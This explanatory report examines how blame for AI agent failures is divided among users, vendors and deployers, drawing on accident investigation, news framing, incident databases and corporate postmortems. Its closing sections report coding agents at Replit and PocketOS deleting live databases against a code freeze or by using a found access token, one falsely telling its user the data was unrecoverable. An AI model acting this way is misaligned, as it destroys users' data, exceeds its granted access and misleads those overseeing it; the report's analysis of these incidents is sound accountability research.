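| Pipeline | 11 | 27–36% | 91% | 0 |
| Hazardous materials | 8 | 38% | 88–100% | 0 |
| All | 114 | 59–67% | 77–83% | 15–16 |

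Only about one report in seven blamed individuals without also citing an organisation. Holloway and Johnson concluded that, at least in its major investigations, the NTSB keeps investigating after it has found someone to blame. They excluded the board's shorter accident briefs, so their result may not hold for routine cases.

Holden's count and Holloway and Johnson's could both be right, because a report can name the crew as the main cause and still list the airline as a contributor. The two counts come closest in aviation, where nine of Holloway and Johnson's 30 reports cited individuals and no organisation, compared with six or seven of their other 84. Even when investigators attribute an accident mainly to the pilots, organisational faults may lie behind it. *Organizational Factors in Commercial Aviation Accidents*, by von Thaden, Wiegmann and Shappell, found inadequate procedures among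 the factors behind such accidents between 1990 and 2000.

The NTSB separates the "probable cause" of an accident from "contributing" factors, and it seldom lists design as a probable cause. Holloway and Johnson published two analysts' counts of each for road accidents. In the first analyst's count, human error made up 20 of the 44 probable causes and 9 of the 41 contributing factors, while design made up 1 and 11. In the second analyst's count, design made up 4 of 49 probable causes and 15 of 46 contributing factors. Investigators did notice design faults, such as a coach without seat belts, but they usually listed them as contributing factors, so someone who reads only a headline may never learn of them.

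Investigators who look beyond the operator don't necessarily focus on the vendor either. Holloway and Johnson classified about half of the causes they counted as organisational, a category that covers failures by companies and regulators, such as a bus company's poor supervision of its drivers. About a sixth were equipment causes, which include design and manufacturing. An investigator who applied the system approach to an agent failure might similarly spend more time on the deployer's passwords and backups than on the product.

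Board members disagree about how to rank causes. In a 2016 debate over a derailment that had killed eight people, member Bella Dinh-Zarr wanted to name the lack of positive train control, a system that automatically slows a speeding train, as the probable cause and demote the engineer's error to a contributing factor (Monforton, 2016). The board's staff and chairman opposed her proposal. In another case Robert Sumwalt, who later became chairman, objected that a draft blamed "the last person who made the last mistake", and the final version did not focus on the crew.

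That quotation comes from Aerossurance's *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)*, which keeps a running count of how many of the board's probable causes focus on the crew. The proportion fell from 5.5 out of 8 soon after Sumwalt took over to 8.5 out of 17 by May 2021. The numbers are small and the scoring is one consultancy's judgment, but the drop suggests investigators' habits can change.

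### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

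Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. An Associated Press report opened with the operators' failure to understand what was happening and mentioned the poorly designed control room only at the end. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

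In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, called a stall, and all 228 people on board died. The design of the controls made recovery harder. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the stick. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back.

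French investigators listed the sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training and actions among the causes. American news outlets focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that plane.

Elish explains how rules can steer blame towards the operator before an accident happens. An American regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although software controls most of a modern flight. Certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under these rules, when a handover goes badly, only the pilot can be found to have failed, even though research shows that people handle sudden handovers poorly and lose skill and attention while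 a machine does the work. A vendor could create the same situation by declaring that its agent works as intended whenever it asks for approval first.

Operators do not always become a moral crumple zone when an automated system fails. In the 1980s a computerised radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, after technicians had typed commands quickly and in the wrong order. The *New York Times* attributed the harm to a "Computer Mistake". Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had found the manufacturer at fault, the technicians could not see the malfunction, and the machine had plainly failed to do what its makers intended. On this account, users of AI agents are most exposed to blame when news of a failure spreads within days and the agent did roughly what its design allowed.

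Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea and quoted headlines that fit it, but did not count how often reporters covered the accidents differently. Elish acknowledges that the operators also made serious mistakes. The examples therefore show that an account of an accident can leave out most of its causes even if everything it says about the operator is true.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

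In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber was both vendor and deployer, so the only human supervisor at the scene was a worker Uber had put there.

After a self-driving Uber hit a pedestrian in Tempe, the first headlines were about the car. Coverage turned to the driver when a video showed her looking down until just before the impact. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault and that the driver could face charges. Two months later, the NTSB's preliminary report described failures in the software, which had not recognised the pedestrian. The Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

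In its final report in 2019, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the pedestrian's own conduct.

The human factors consultant Marc Green finds this ranking inexplicable. The car had completed the same route 72 times without trouble, and Green considers a loss of vigilance inevitable in those conditions. He thinks the term "automation complacency" wrongly places the fault in the driver's mind rather than in the situation. His objection is stronger when a driver's attention drifts than when a driver looks at a phone. Boredom may make a phone more tempting, but police believed that Vasquez had been streaming a television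 show, which most people could resist doing. A fair account would hold her responsible for that choice and Uber responsible for relying on one bored person as its last safeguard.

Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

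Uber still came under pressure long before any of this. It suspended its road tests the day after the crash, and within about a week Arizona's governor had barred it from testing in the state, although the police chief was suggesting that the driver was at fault. A vendor can face serious consequences even when officials blame someone else. But a death on a public road attracts far more attention than a lost database, so vendors may face less pressure after most agent failures.

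### Inattention that a company can foresee

An investigator can also ask whether the company should have expected the operator's mistake. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked this about Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla had long told drivers that they remained responsible. Elish quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, warning in 2015 that drivers could not yet "abdicate responsibility".

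The regulator ended its investigation in April 2024, after reviewing hundreds of crashes. It found that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. It judged that Tesla's methods of keeping drivers attentive were too weak for a system that let them do so little. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings. The regulator then opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough.

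The regulator treated inattention as a predictable result of the product's design, and one the manufacturer could reduce. It did not have to find the drivers innocent to do this, and its reasoning held whatever a court might decide about a particular driver. By the same reasoning, ordinary users' tendency to stop reading the prompt at the clinics would be a fault in the product, even if this bookkeeper was careless too. Regulation is therefore one way to put pressure on a vendor however the public judges the user, provided that the regulator has the power to act.

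### Reporting without punishment

In 1991 Robin Wascher, a controller in Los Angeles, cleared an airliner to land on a runway where another plane was waiting, and dozens of people died. Asterisk's *Why You've Never Been in a Plane Crash* recounts that nobody punished or prosecuted her. She gave investigators a full and honest account at the public hearing and could have returned to her job, but chose not to. Investigators could then ask what in the system had allowed a single memory lapse to cause a fatal crash.

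Aviation applies the same principle to mistakes that harm nobody. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and mechanics. It removes names before sharing the contents, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it promptly. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA is a good host because it cannot fine anyone or suspend a licence.

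These near misses are useful because they reveal a latent condition before it kills someone. Wangler, Fujikawa and colleagues (2011), in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, add that people who report them have less to fear, since nobody can sue over harm that didn't happen. But protection alone does not produce reports. A British system open to about 1,600 chiropractors had few users at first, partly because people were unaware of it.

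Reason defined what safety researchers call a just culture as a shared understanding of where the line lies between mistakes that deserve punishment and those that don't. Wangler and colleagues stress that it does not mean a total absence of blame. Under a just culture, an engineer who gives an agent too broad an access token because the setup page is confusing should be able to say so safely, but that protection should not extend to an engineer who does it to steal data.

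Software companies have a related practice called the blameless postmortem, which Longreads connects to this aviation tradition in its introduction to the Asterisk essay. After a failure, the people involved write down what they did, what they saw and what they expected to happen, and their employer promises not to punish them for it. The group then looks for changes that would have stopped the mistake or limited the damage. The engineer with the broad token may never mention the confusing setup page if they expect to be fired.

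### Whether removing blame removes accountability

Some safety professionals think this has gone too far. SHP, a British magazine for the profession, complains that many practitioners now want to eliminate accountability by treating every error as something the system made people do. The economic model partly supports this complaint, because users who never bear any of the harm have no reason to keep backups. A just culture addresses only part of the complaint. It still penalizes reckless acts, but much of the care that users can take is so ordinary that failing to take it isn't reckless.

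Operators who report mistakes and companies that design products need different treatment. An operator who expects punishment can keep quiet about a near miss, which then goes unrecorded. Operators also have to act quickly and under pressure, while the maker of a hospital pump, as Thimbleby and colleagues point out, had years to refine its design. Penalizing the company is therefore more likely to lead to extra care than penalizing the operator.

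Companies can also keep quiet. Thimbleby and colleagues warn that inquiries into what went wrong can fuel litigation, secrecy and denial. If candid statements in a vendor's postmortem become evidence against the vendor, its lawyers will want the postmortem to be less candid. Penalties are less likely to discourage candor if they depend on the harm, or on whether the company hid information about it, rather than on what the company admits.

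Investigation agencies already separate finding causes from assigning liability to some extent. Under Canadian law, assigning fault or liability is not the safety board's job, according to *Systemic Failures and Human Error in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports* (Johnson and Holloway, 2004). American law bars litigants from using the NTSB's conclusions about cause in a suit for damages, although they can still sue a manufacturer on other evidence. The public and the press can interpret those conclusions however they like, so when investigators name the operator in the probable cause, the finding may affect a company's reputation even where it has no legal force.

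### From a finding to a safer product

Safety problems can go unfixed even after they are correctly diagnosed. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. At the NTSB's meeting on the accident a year later, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence", as Australian Aviation's *Washington mid-air collision was ‘100% preventable’, NTSB says* reports. According to Starling Insights, a working group inside the Federal Aviation Administration had recommended changing the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013. The agency did not change it, and the helicopter was flying that route when it hit the airliner.

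The agency is a regulator with nothing to sell, so its inaction is weak evidence of how a vendor would respond to the threat of losing customers. It does show that a known latent condition can go unfixed for more than a decade when nobody with the power to fix it feels enough pressure to do so. Blameless investigation identifies such conditions, but the pressure to fix them has to come from elsewhere.

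Accident reports rarely show whether blame pushed a company to make a safety change. Investigators cannot observe what the company would have spent if they had blamed someone else. When a manufacturer makes a change, it may be responding to the report, lawsuits, a regulator's order or its own engineers, who may have planned the change already. Airbus had started replacing the faulty airspeed sensors before Flight 447 crashed. To isolate the effect of blame, a researcher would need to compare how similar companies, or the same company over time, responded to findings that placed the fault on different parties.

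Accidents with detailed reports are also unusual. Aloisio and Marais (2020), in *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, compared 30 accidents with 33 failed engineering projects and found far more public information about the accidents, because companies seldom release details of their internal failures and neutral bodies seldom investigate those failures. Most agent failures that cost money but no lives will probably also leave little public information. The public will then learn about them from the people involved and from reporters, neither of whom can force the vendor to hand over its logs.

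## How news reports and incident databases assign fault

People usually learn of an agent failure from a reporter, who decides what to put in the headline, whom to quote and which mistakes to mention. Experiments with reports of road crashes suggest that such choices can change whom readers blame.

### Crash reports about pedestrians

Tara Goddard, Kelcie Ralph and two colleagues reviewed 200 news articles about crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists. According to *Research*, a Rutgers University summary of their work (Hannigan, 2021), reporters repeatedly wrote "a pedestrian was hit", even when nobody had established how the crash happened. That wording leaves out the driver and focuses on the victim, and linguists have found that readers put more blame on whoever is the focus of a sentence. Reporters also tended to treat each crash as an isolated event.

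The four researchers then had people read a report of a crash and say who was responsible.

| Version of the report | Wording | Readers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Focuses on the pedestrian | Tended to blame the pedestrian |
| Driver-focused | Makes the driver the subject and calls the event a "crash", not an "accident" | Were much less likely to blame the pedestrian |
| Thematic | Includes crash statistics and a description of the road | Moved blame from the pedestrian to the road, and gave more support to lower speed limits and redesigned streets |

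BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet for reporters, says the driver-focused version reduced blame by 30%. It doesn't give the starting level, so the change in ratings could be large or small.

The thematic version matters most for vendors because it led readers to blame a design and support changing it. A similar report on an agent failure would state how many other customers had lost data the same way and what access the product requests by default. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers of such a report would blame the vendor more.

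A single detail can also influence whom readers blame. *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (Goddard, Ralph and colleagues, 2019) advises care with facts that invite readers to imagine the victim acting differently. A reporter who mentions that a pedestrian was outside a crosswalk should check whether one was available and add that crossing elsewhere is legal in many places. Similarly, a reporter who mentions that the veterinary clinics' bookkeeper switched off the confirmation prompt could add that the prompt had already interrupted about two hundred harmless steps.

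The researchers also object to "a car hit a person", since nobody would write that a hammer hit someone. This objection applies less well to agents. Unlike a hammer, an agent chooses what to do, including which commands to run, so "an AI agent deleted the database" is accurate, though it leaves out everyone who could have prevented the deletion.

### Advice for users and support for regulation

A reporter may end a story about a deleted database with advice, such as keeping backups and giving agents narrow permissions. The advice is sound, but it could make stricter rules for vendors seem less necessary.

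The closest evidence comes from climate policy. David Hagmann and colleagues asked people whether they supported a carbon tax, and also presented a plan to enrol households in a renewable energy programme by default. Mother Jones' *Support for Climate Change Policies Is a Mile Wide* (2019) reports that support for the tax fell from 70% to 53% after people heard about the plan. A second round gave similar results, though the magazine cautions that the samples were only moderately large. Hagmann and colleagues suggest that the plan gave people false hope of solving the problem at little cost.

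The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the default plan would achieve, according to Carnegie Mellon University. They still supported the plan as much as before. So if a reporter who gives users advice also explains which failures it would not have prevented, the advice probably won't weaken support for regulation.

Chater and Loewenstein (2023) make a broader version of this argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame*. They contrast policies that try to change individuals' behaviour with policies that change the system they act in, and contend that the focus on individuals has led behavioural policy astray. In a reply published with the article, *The real cause of our complicity*, Hertwig (2023) agrees that behavioural scientists have become complicit with corporations in blaming social problems on individual weakness, but thinks the criticism should extend to the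 field's preoccupation with human irrationality.

None of this research concerned software. A carbon tax obviously costs voters money, so they may welcome an excuse to avoid it. The cost of rules for AI vendors is less visible to the public, so advice to users might do less to reduce support for those rules.

### Who appears in coverage of AI failures

No one seems to have published a count of whom reporters hold responsible for agent failures. The closest study, *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on news articles. It examined which parties the records name and how those parties responded, but not how strongly each article blamed them.

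The records listed both a developer and a deployer for 71.5% of incidents, but a response was no more likely when a company could be identified. The same organisation developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents that the database's editors marked as having a response. Of the 163 reports that the editors marked as responses, only five contained an official public response from a developer or deployer.

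In other reports, companies answering journalists or regulators often blamed a third party or the user. In one case, a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. A vendor can therefore influence who is blamed by answering a reporter's question.

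Model developers may be better protected from public blame when another company deploys their model. Richards and colleagues found no responses from large technology companies when other businesses had deployed their language models, but several in similar cases where the technology company had deployed the model itself. This evidence is weak because there were so few responses in total.

Reporters can also blame the vendor when failures repeat. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car, one reporter noted that this was the third such crash with an emergency vehicle and asked why Tesla was allowed to sell an unfinished system. The reporter treated the crash as part of a pattern, much as Goddard and colleagues recommend, and blamed the company rather than the driver.

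### Headlines about a deleted database

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental firms. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Five headlines about this one event can only illustrate how reporters might assign fault. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) links to three of them, from Tom's Hardware, PC Gamer and Cyber Security News. The others are MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* and Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds*.

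| Outlet | Grammatical subject | Vendors or products named | How PocketOS appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | AI coding agent | Claude, Cursor, Anthropic | "company" |
| PC Gamer | AI | None | "company" |
| Cyber Security News | AI coding agent | Claude | Not at all |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | AI agent | Claude | Not at all |
| Notebookcheck | AI coding agent | None | "startup" |

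The software is the subject of all five headlines. Only the first includes a vendor's name, to describe the tool, and none mentions the user or the broad access token the agent used. Someone who reads only the headline gets a story much like the one Carro and Lagnado gave their participants, who mainly blamed an AI for hacking a bank.

Titles in the AI Incident Database follow the same pattern. The database's *AI agent systems* page includes ten incidents in which agents destroyed users' data or tried to, and all ten titles present the software as the actor. When somebody used an agent to attack others, the title usually starts with the attacker, as in "Threat Actor Reportedly Used Hermes AI Agent". Editors and reporters apparently make a person the subject when that person meant harm, and the software otherwise.

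These headlines are not evidence that reporters habitually blame users. However, the story began with a public post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who complained of "systemic failures" by the companies that supplied the AI and other digital services. If a vendor had told the story first, the headlines might have mentioned the token.

### "Rogue" AI

Tom's Hardware ended its headline with the words "goes rogue". People usually say this of an employee or soldier who stops obeying orders. Applied to an AI agent, the phrase implies that nobody asked for the deletion, which helps the user, and that the agent escaped its makers' control, which may help the vendor.

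*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI agent. Calls to punish a "rogue" chatbot by deleting it would likewise direct blame away from the people who control it. The review says researchers still need controlled studies to find out how much such language matters.

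Calling an agent "rogue" could also hurt the vendor, since a product that does something destructive that nobody asked for sounds defective. Nguyen and colleagues based a benchmark on this idea in their experiment, comparing mock jurors' verdicts with one in which the company behind the AI takes on all of the AI's fault. They cite the American judge Roger Traynor's 1944 argument that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. The word "rogue" increases the vendor's share of the blame if readers think of the agent as a product, but may reduce it if they think of the agent as an independent wrongdoer.

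Experiments haven't settled which reading is more common, so the claim that "rogue" wording protects vendors is plausible but unproven.

Reporters may make an AI agent seem more at fault by quoting its apology. PC Gamer, for example, wrote in a headline that the AI "cheerfully admits" to violating every principle it was given. A language model can produce a convincing confession whether or not it explains the model's behaviour, so investigators should check such text against the agent's logs. The confession is still a good reason to ask why the vendor relied on instructions that the agent could ignore.

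A headline can be more informative without being much longer. A reporter could write that Anysphere's Cursor agent used a broad access token to delete a customer's database, naming the vendor and mentioning the permission without assigning fault.

### How the incident databases work

Researchers studying many failures at once usually use three public sources. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of them collect their entries.

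People submit reports they have found to the AI Incident Database. Most are news articles, but some are legal filings, academic papers or social media posts. Editors check each submission and group reports of the same event. By the first half of 2026, the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, and contained 1,460 incidents.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automatic monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and irrelevant stories. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

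The third source, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, collects no reports of its own. It uses language models to classify entries from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity, and covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

The AI Incident Database's page on agents listed at least 49 incidents by late November 2026. Judging by their titles, about sixteen involved people who used or manipulated agents to attack others, and about a dozen involved agents that caused trouble during companies' or governments' own tests and research. Only about twenty were other kinds of failure or complaint, including the ten in which data was destroyed or endangered.

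None of these totals measures how often agents fail. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 109 new incident numbers from February to April 2026, the last of them 1470, and some described older events. The numbers then rose faster, reaching 1846 by late November. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a rise like this can come from more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use. The OECD may also count the same event more than once, because its software processes articles in a four-day window and may record a later article as a new incident.

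Individual entries also vary widely in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues found twelve entries for 2025 that involved chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. Most concerned a single person or a safety test, but a few covered many users, and the researchers estimated that the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

### The PocketOS entry, field by field

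The two main incident databases record the same deletion differently. The OECD's entry is titled *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

| Field | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic | No field shown |
| Deployer | PocketOS and Jer Crane | No field shown |
| Harmed parties | PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses | Business and consumers |
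| Main cause | AI | No field shown, but the summary mentions a misinterpreted task |
| Intent | Unintentional | No field shown |
| Kind of problem | Lack of capability or robustness | Robustness and digital security |

The AI Incident Database lists two vendors and the customer, but it gives the cause only as "AI". Its description mentions the broad token that let the agent delete data held by Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, although no field records what access the agent had, who granted it or whether the product asked for confirmation. Railway's service is listed as a system, but Railway is not listed as a developer, even though it patched its safeguards afterwards, according to the description. A researcher who used only the coded fields would therefore miss a company that improved its product.

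The database's editors define the "deployer" as whoever is responsible for the system when it operates in the real world, which could mean a vendor, a customer or an individual user. They list the company Replit as both developer and deployer for a deletion by its agent. For similar deletions at PocketOS and at the education site DataTalks.Club, and for one of a family's photos, they list the customers as deployers. When Google's Antigravity tool wiped a man's drive, they listed both Google and the man as deployers. A study that compared how often "developers" and "deployers" were involved could therefore reach a conclusion about users that depended on the editors' choices.

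Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, avoided this problem by reassigning the roles based on the original articles. They followed the EU's AI Act, under which someone who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer.

The OECD monitor's PocketOS page has no deployer field, but the monitor's summaries can still assign fault. The PocketOS summary, written by a language model, attributes the deletion to the agent's mistake. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), about the DataTalks.Club deletion, blames "overreliance and insufficient safeguards" in its machine-written summary and mentions the lack of manual review and backup validation in the explanation below it. Both agents destroyed a production database and its backups. The model may have repeated each site founder's account, in which case a database entry can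 preserve the first account of a failure unchecked.

### What "human" and "AI" mean as causes

In July 2026 the AI Incident Database listed the main cause as AI in 699 incidents, humans in 281, and something else in 8. This cause field does not necessarily show whether users or machines are at fault.

The "human" code includes choosing poor training data, designing a system with malicious intent and using a system improperly, so a vendor's bad decision and a user's bad instruction can receive the same code. The "AI" code means that the harm arose from the system's own decisions or actions. It doesn't identify who built the system or who could have restrained it. If the clinics' deletion were added to the database, a coder could choose "AI" because the agent matched the wrong records, or "human" because the bookkeeper switched off the prompt, but neither code would record that the prompt was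 badly designed.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the share of incidents attributed to humans has risen every year since 2021. The share of intentional incidents rose over the same period, and tools that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents. Much of the rise therefore probably reflects scams and fake images rather than people increasingly blaming users for accidents.

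Language models assign these codes, and there is little evidence of how accurate they are. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. On questions about cause, every model agreed with the experts' final answers more often than the experts had initially agreed with each other. That suggests the models can apply the categories consistently, but even consistent coding can't distinguish users from vendors when a single category covers both.

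Newer work suggests more useful fields. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records whether a safeguard existed, whether it held, and whether the agent acted itself or a person acted on its output. It also separates real harm from researchers' demonstrations. Enkrypt AI warns that its counts reflect who publishes, so they shouldn't be used to rank vendors.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose explaining an incident through a chain of three kinds of factor instead of a single cause. System factors include training and the software around the model, contextual factors include the task and the tools the agent can reach, and cognitive errors include misunderstanding a request. In the clinics' case, the agent's assumption about shared phone numbers was a cognitive error, and the administrator's password was a contextual factor. To test such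 explanations, an investigator needs logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Public databases usually lack these, partly because the records can contain private information.

### Failures that never reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues compare entry into an incident database to a series of filters. Someone must notice the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and keep a record. The record must reach a person who reports it, and the database's maintainers must find the report and judge it relevant. Dramatic events with English-speaking victims who complain publicly are the most likely to pass every filter.

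An AI failure may go unreported if the user feels at fault. If the bookkeeper tells the manager "I deleted the wrong records", the clinics may never classify the loss as an AI failure, and neither the bookkeeper nor the manager has much reason to contact a reporter. Crane blamed his suppliers, so he had a reason to post about his loss.

Incident databases could badly understate how often users blame themselves if those users are less likely to go public. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents cause 1,000 losses, and users blame themselves for 600 and the product for 400. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second go public, the database receives 6 cases of self-blame and 40 complaints about products. Self-blame would then account for 60% of the losses but only 13% of the entries. The small number of blamed users in databases is therefore weak evidence that people rarely blame users.

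The people who compile the databases introduce biases too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that submitters and reviewers may bring their own political or national leanings, and recommends regular audits. In the AI Incident Database data it examined, Tesla and Facebook were the most frequently listed deployers, with 39 and 36 incidents. Richards and colleagues write that the number of reports about an incident is a poor measure of public attention, because one contributor may add dozens and stop when they run out of time.

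Allmendinger and colleagues combined three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents since 2016 and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of them.

### What companies have to disclose

Publicly traded American companies must disclose important risks to their investors. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies' filings covered the type of risk behind each of 1,901 AI incidents. For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident.

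Coverage was much better, at 67%, for system failures, a category that includes unreliable, inaccurate or insecure systems. Meta, for example, warned investors in January 2026 about "errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Only 1% of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its filings to mention the incident. This could be because incidents put little financial pressure on companies, or because the existing warnings were already broad enough. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company has already disclosed the risk, so a general warning may reduce that pressure.

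However, disclosure can improve safety. One study found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. A technology company, by contrast, can satisfy investors with a warning about what might happen, without publishing its own safety record.

Laws that require incident reports could supply facts that neither reporters nor investors get. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the main laws. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers and deployers of those systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to only a handful of developers and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and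 losses of control. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027.

These reports could reveal much more about causes than news articles do. In a draft of its code of practice for general-purpose models, the EU asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues note that it had not explained how to do the analysis.

Incident reports to authorities in the EU and California would probably have little effect on public blame, because neither requires the authorities to publish them. Most ordinary agent failures would probably also fall outside the reporting rules. Managing a veterinary clinic's client list, for example, is unlikely to count as a high-risk use, and losing the list is not a catastrophe.

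An American rule for automated cars shows what a broader duty to report could achieve. Since 2021, companies have had to report sufficiently serious crashes if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, regardless of who made the mistake. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and they were able to compare these totals with estimates of the distance driven. Under a similar rule for agents, the clinics' deletion would reach a regulator even if the bookkeeper had already apologised for it.

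## Postmortems of agent failures in 2025 and 2026

Postmortems can record what people changed after a failure, which incident databases mostly don't. Six failures from 2025 and 2026 have public accounts detailed enough to compare the explanation with the remedy. In four of them, an agent did damage while people were using it for ordinary work. The other two happened during AI companies' own tests, so there was no customer to blame.

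Most of these accounts were public statements by people with something to lose, unlike the blameless postmortems that engineers write for their colleagues. A customer may want sympathy or compensation, and a company may want to reassure its other customers. Their explanations are therefore better evidence of whom each party blamed than of what caused the failure.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. It still deleted the live database, including records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. Fortune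 reported that he then recovered it himself.

Lemkin blamed Replit in a series of posts on X, asking how anyone could use a tool that "ignores all orders and deletes your database". In a later account, SaaStr accepted a little of the fault because its team had never suspected that the test and live versions of the app shared one database. The Stack, a technology news site, was less sympathetic and ran a headline that attributed the deletion to the "vibe coding" chief executive.

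Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July, two days after Lemkin announced the loss. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, according to NDTV.

The main remedy was to give each app separate databases for development and live use, and to keep the agent out of the live one by default. Masad said that his staff had started rolling this out over the weekend, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it as in beta testing on 24 July. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the company's documentation so that it could look up that function, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

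These were all changes to the product. The most important one, giving each published app its own production database, was still in place in 2026, according to Replit's documentation, although customers with an older type of database had to switch it on. SaaStr judged that this separation would have prevented its loss, but added that customers still had no way to enforce a code freeze.

Replit's customers had noticed the shared database before the company changed it. In a Replit forum thread titled *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a user asks how to update an app without overwriting live data and learns that Replit doesn't directly allow separate databases. Lemkin's complaint may have made this known weakness urgent, but Replit started rolling out the change within days, so it had possibly begun the work already.

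### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway

The deletion at PocketOS began with a routine job in a test environment on Friday 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, found that its login details didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the backups seemed to be deleted with it. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old, so on Saturday morning car rental firms faced customers whose bookings they could not find.

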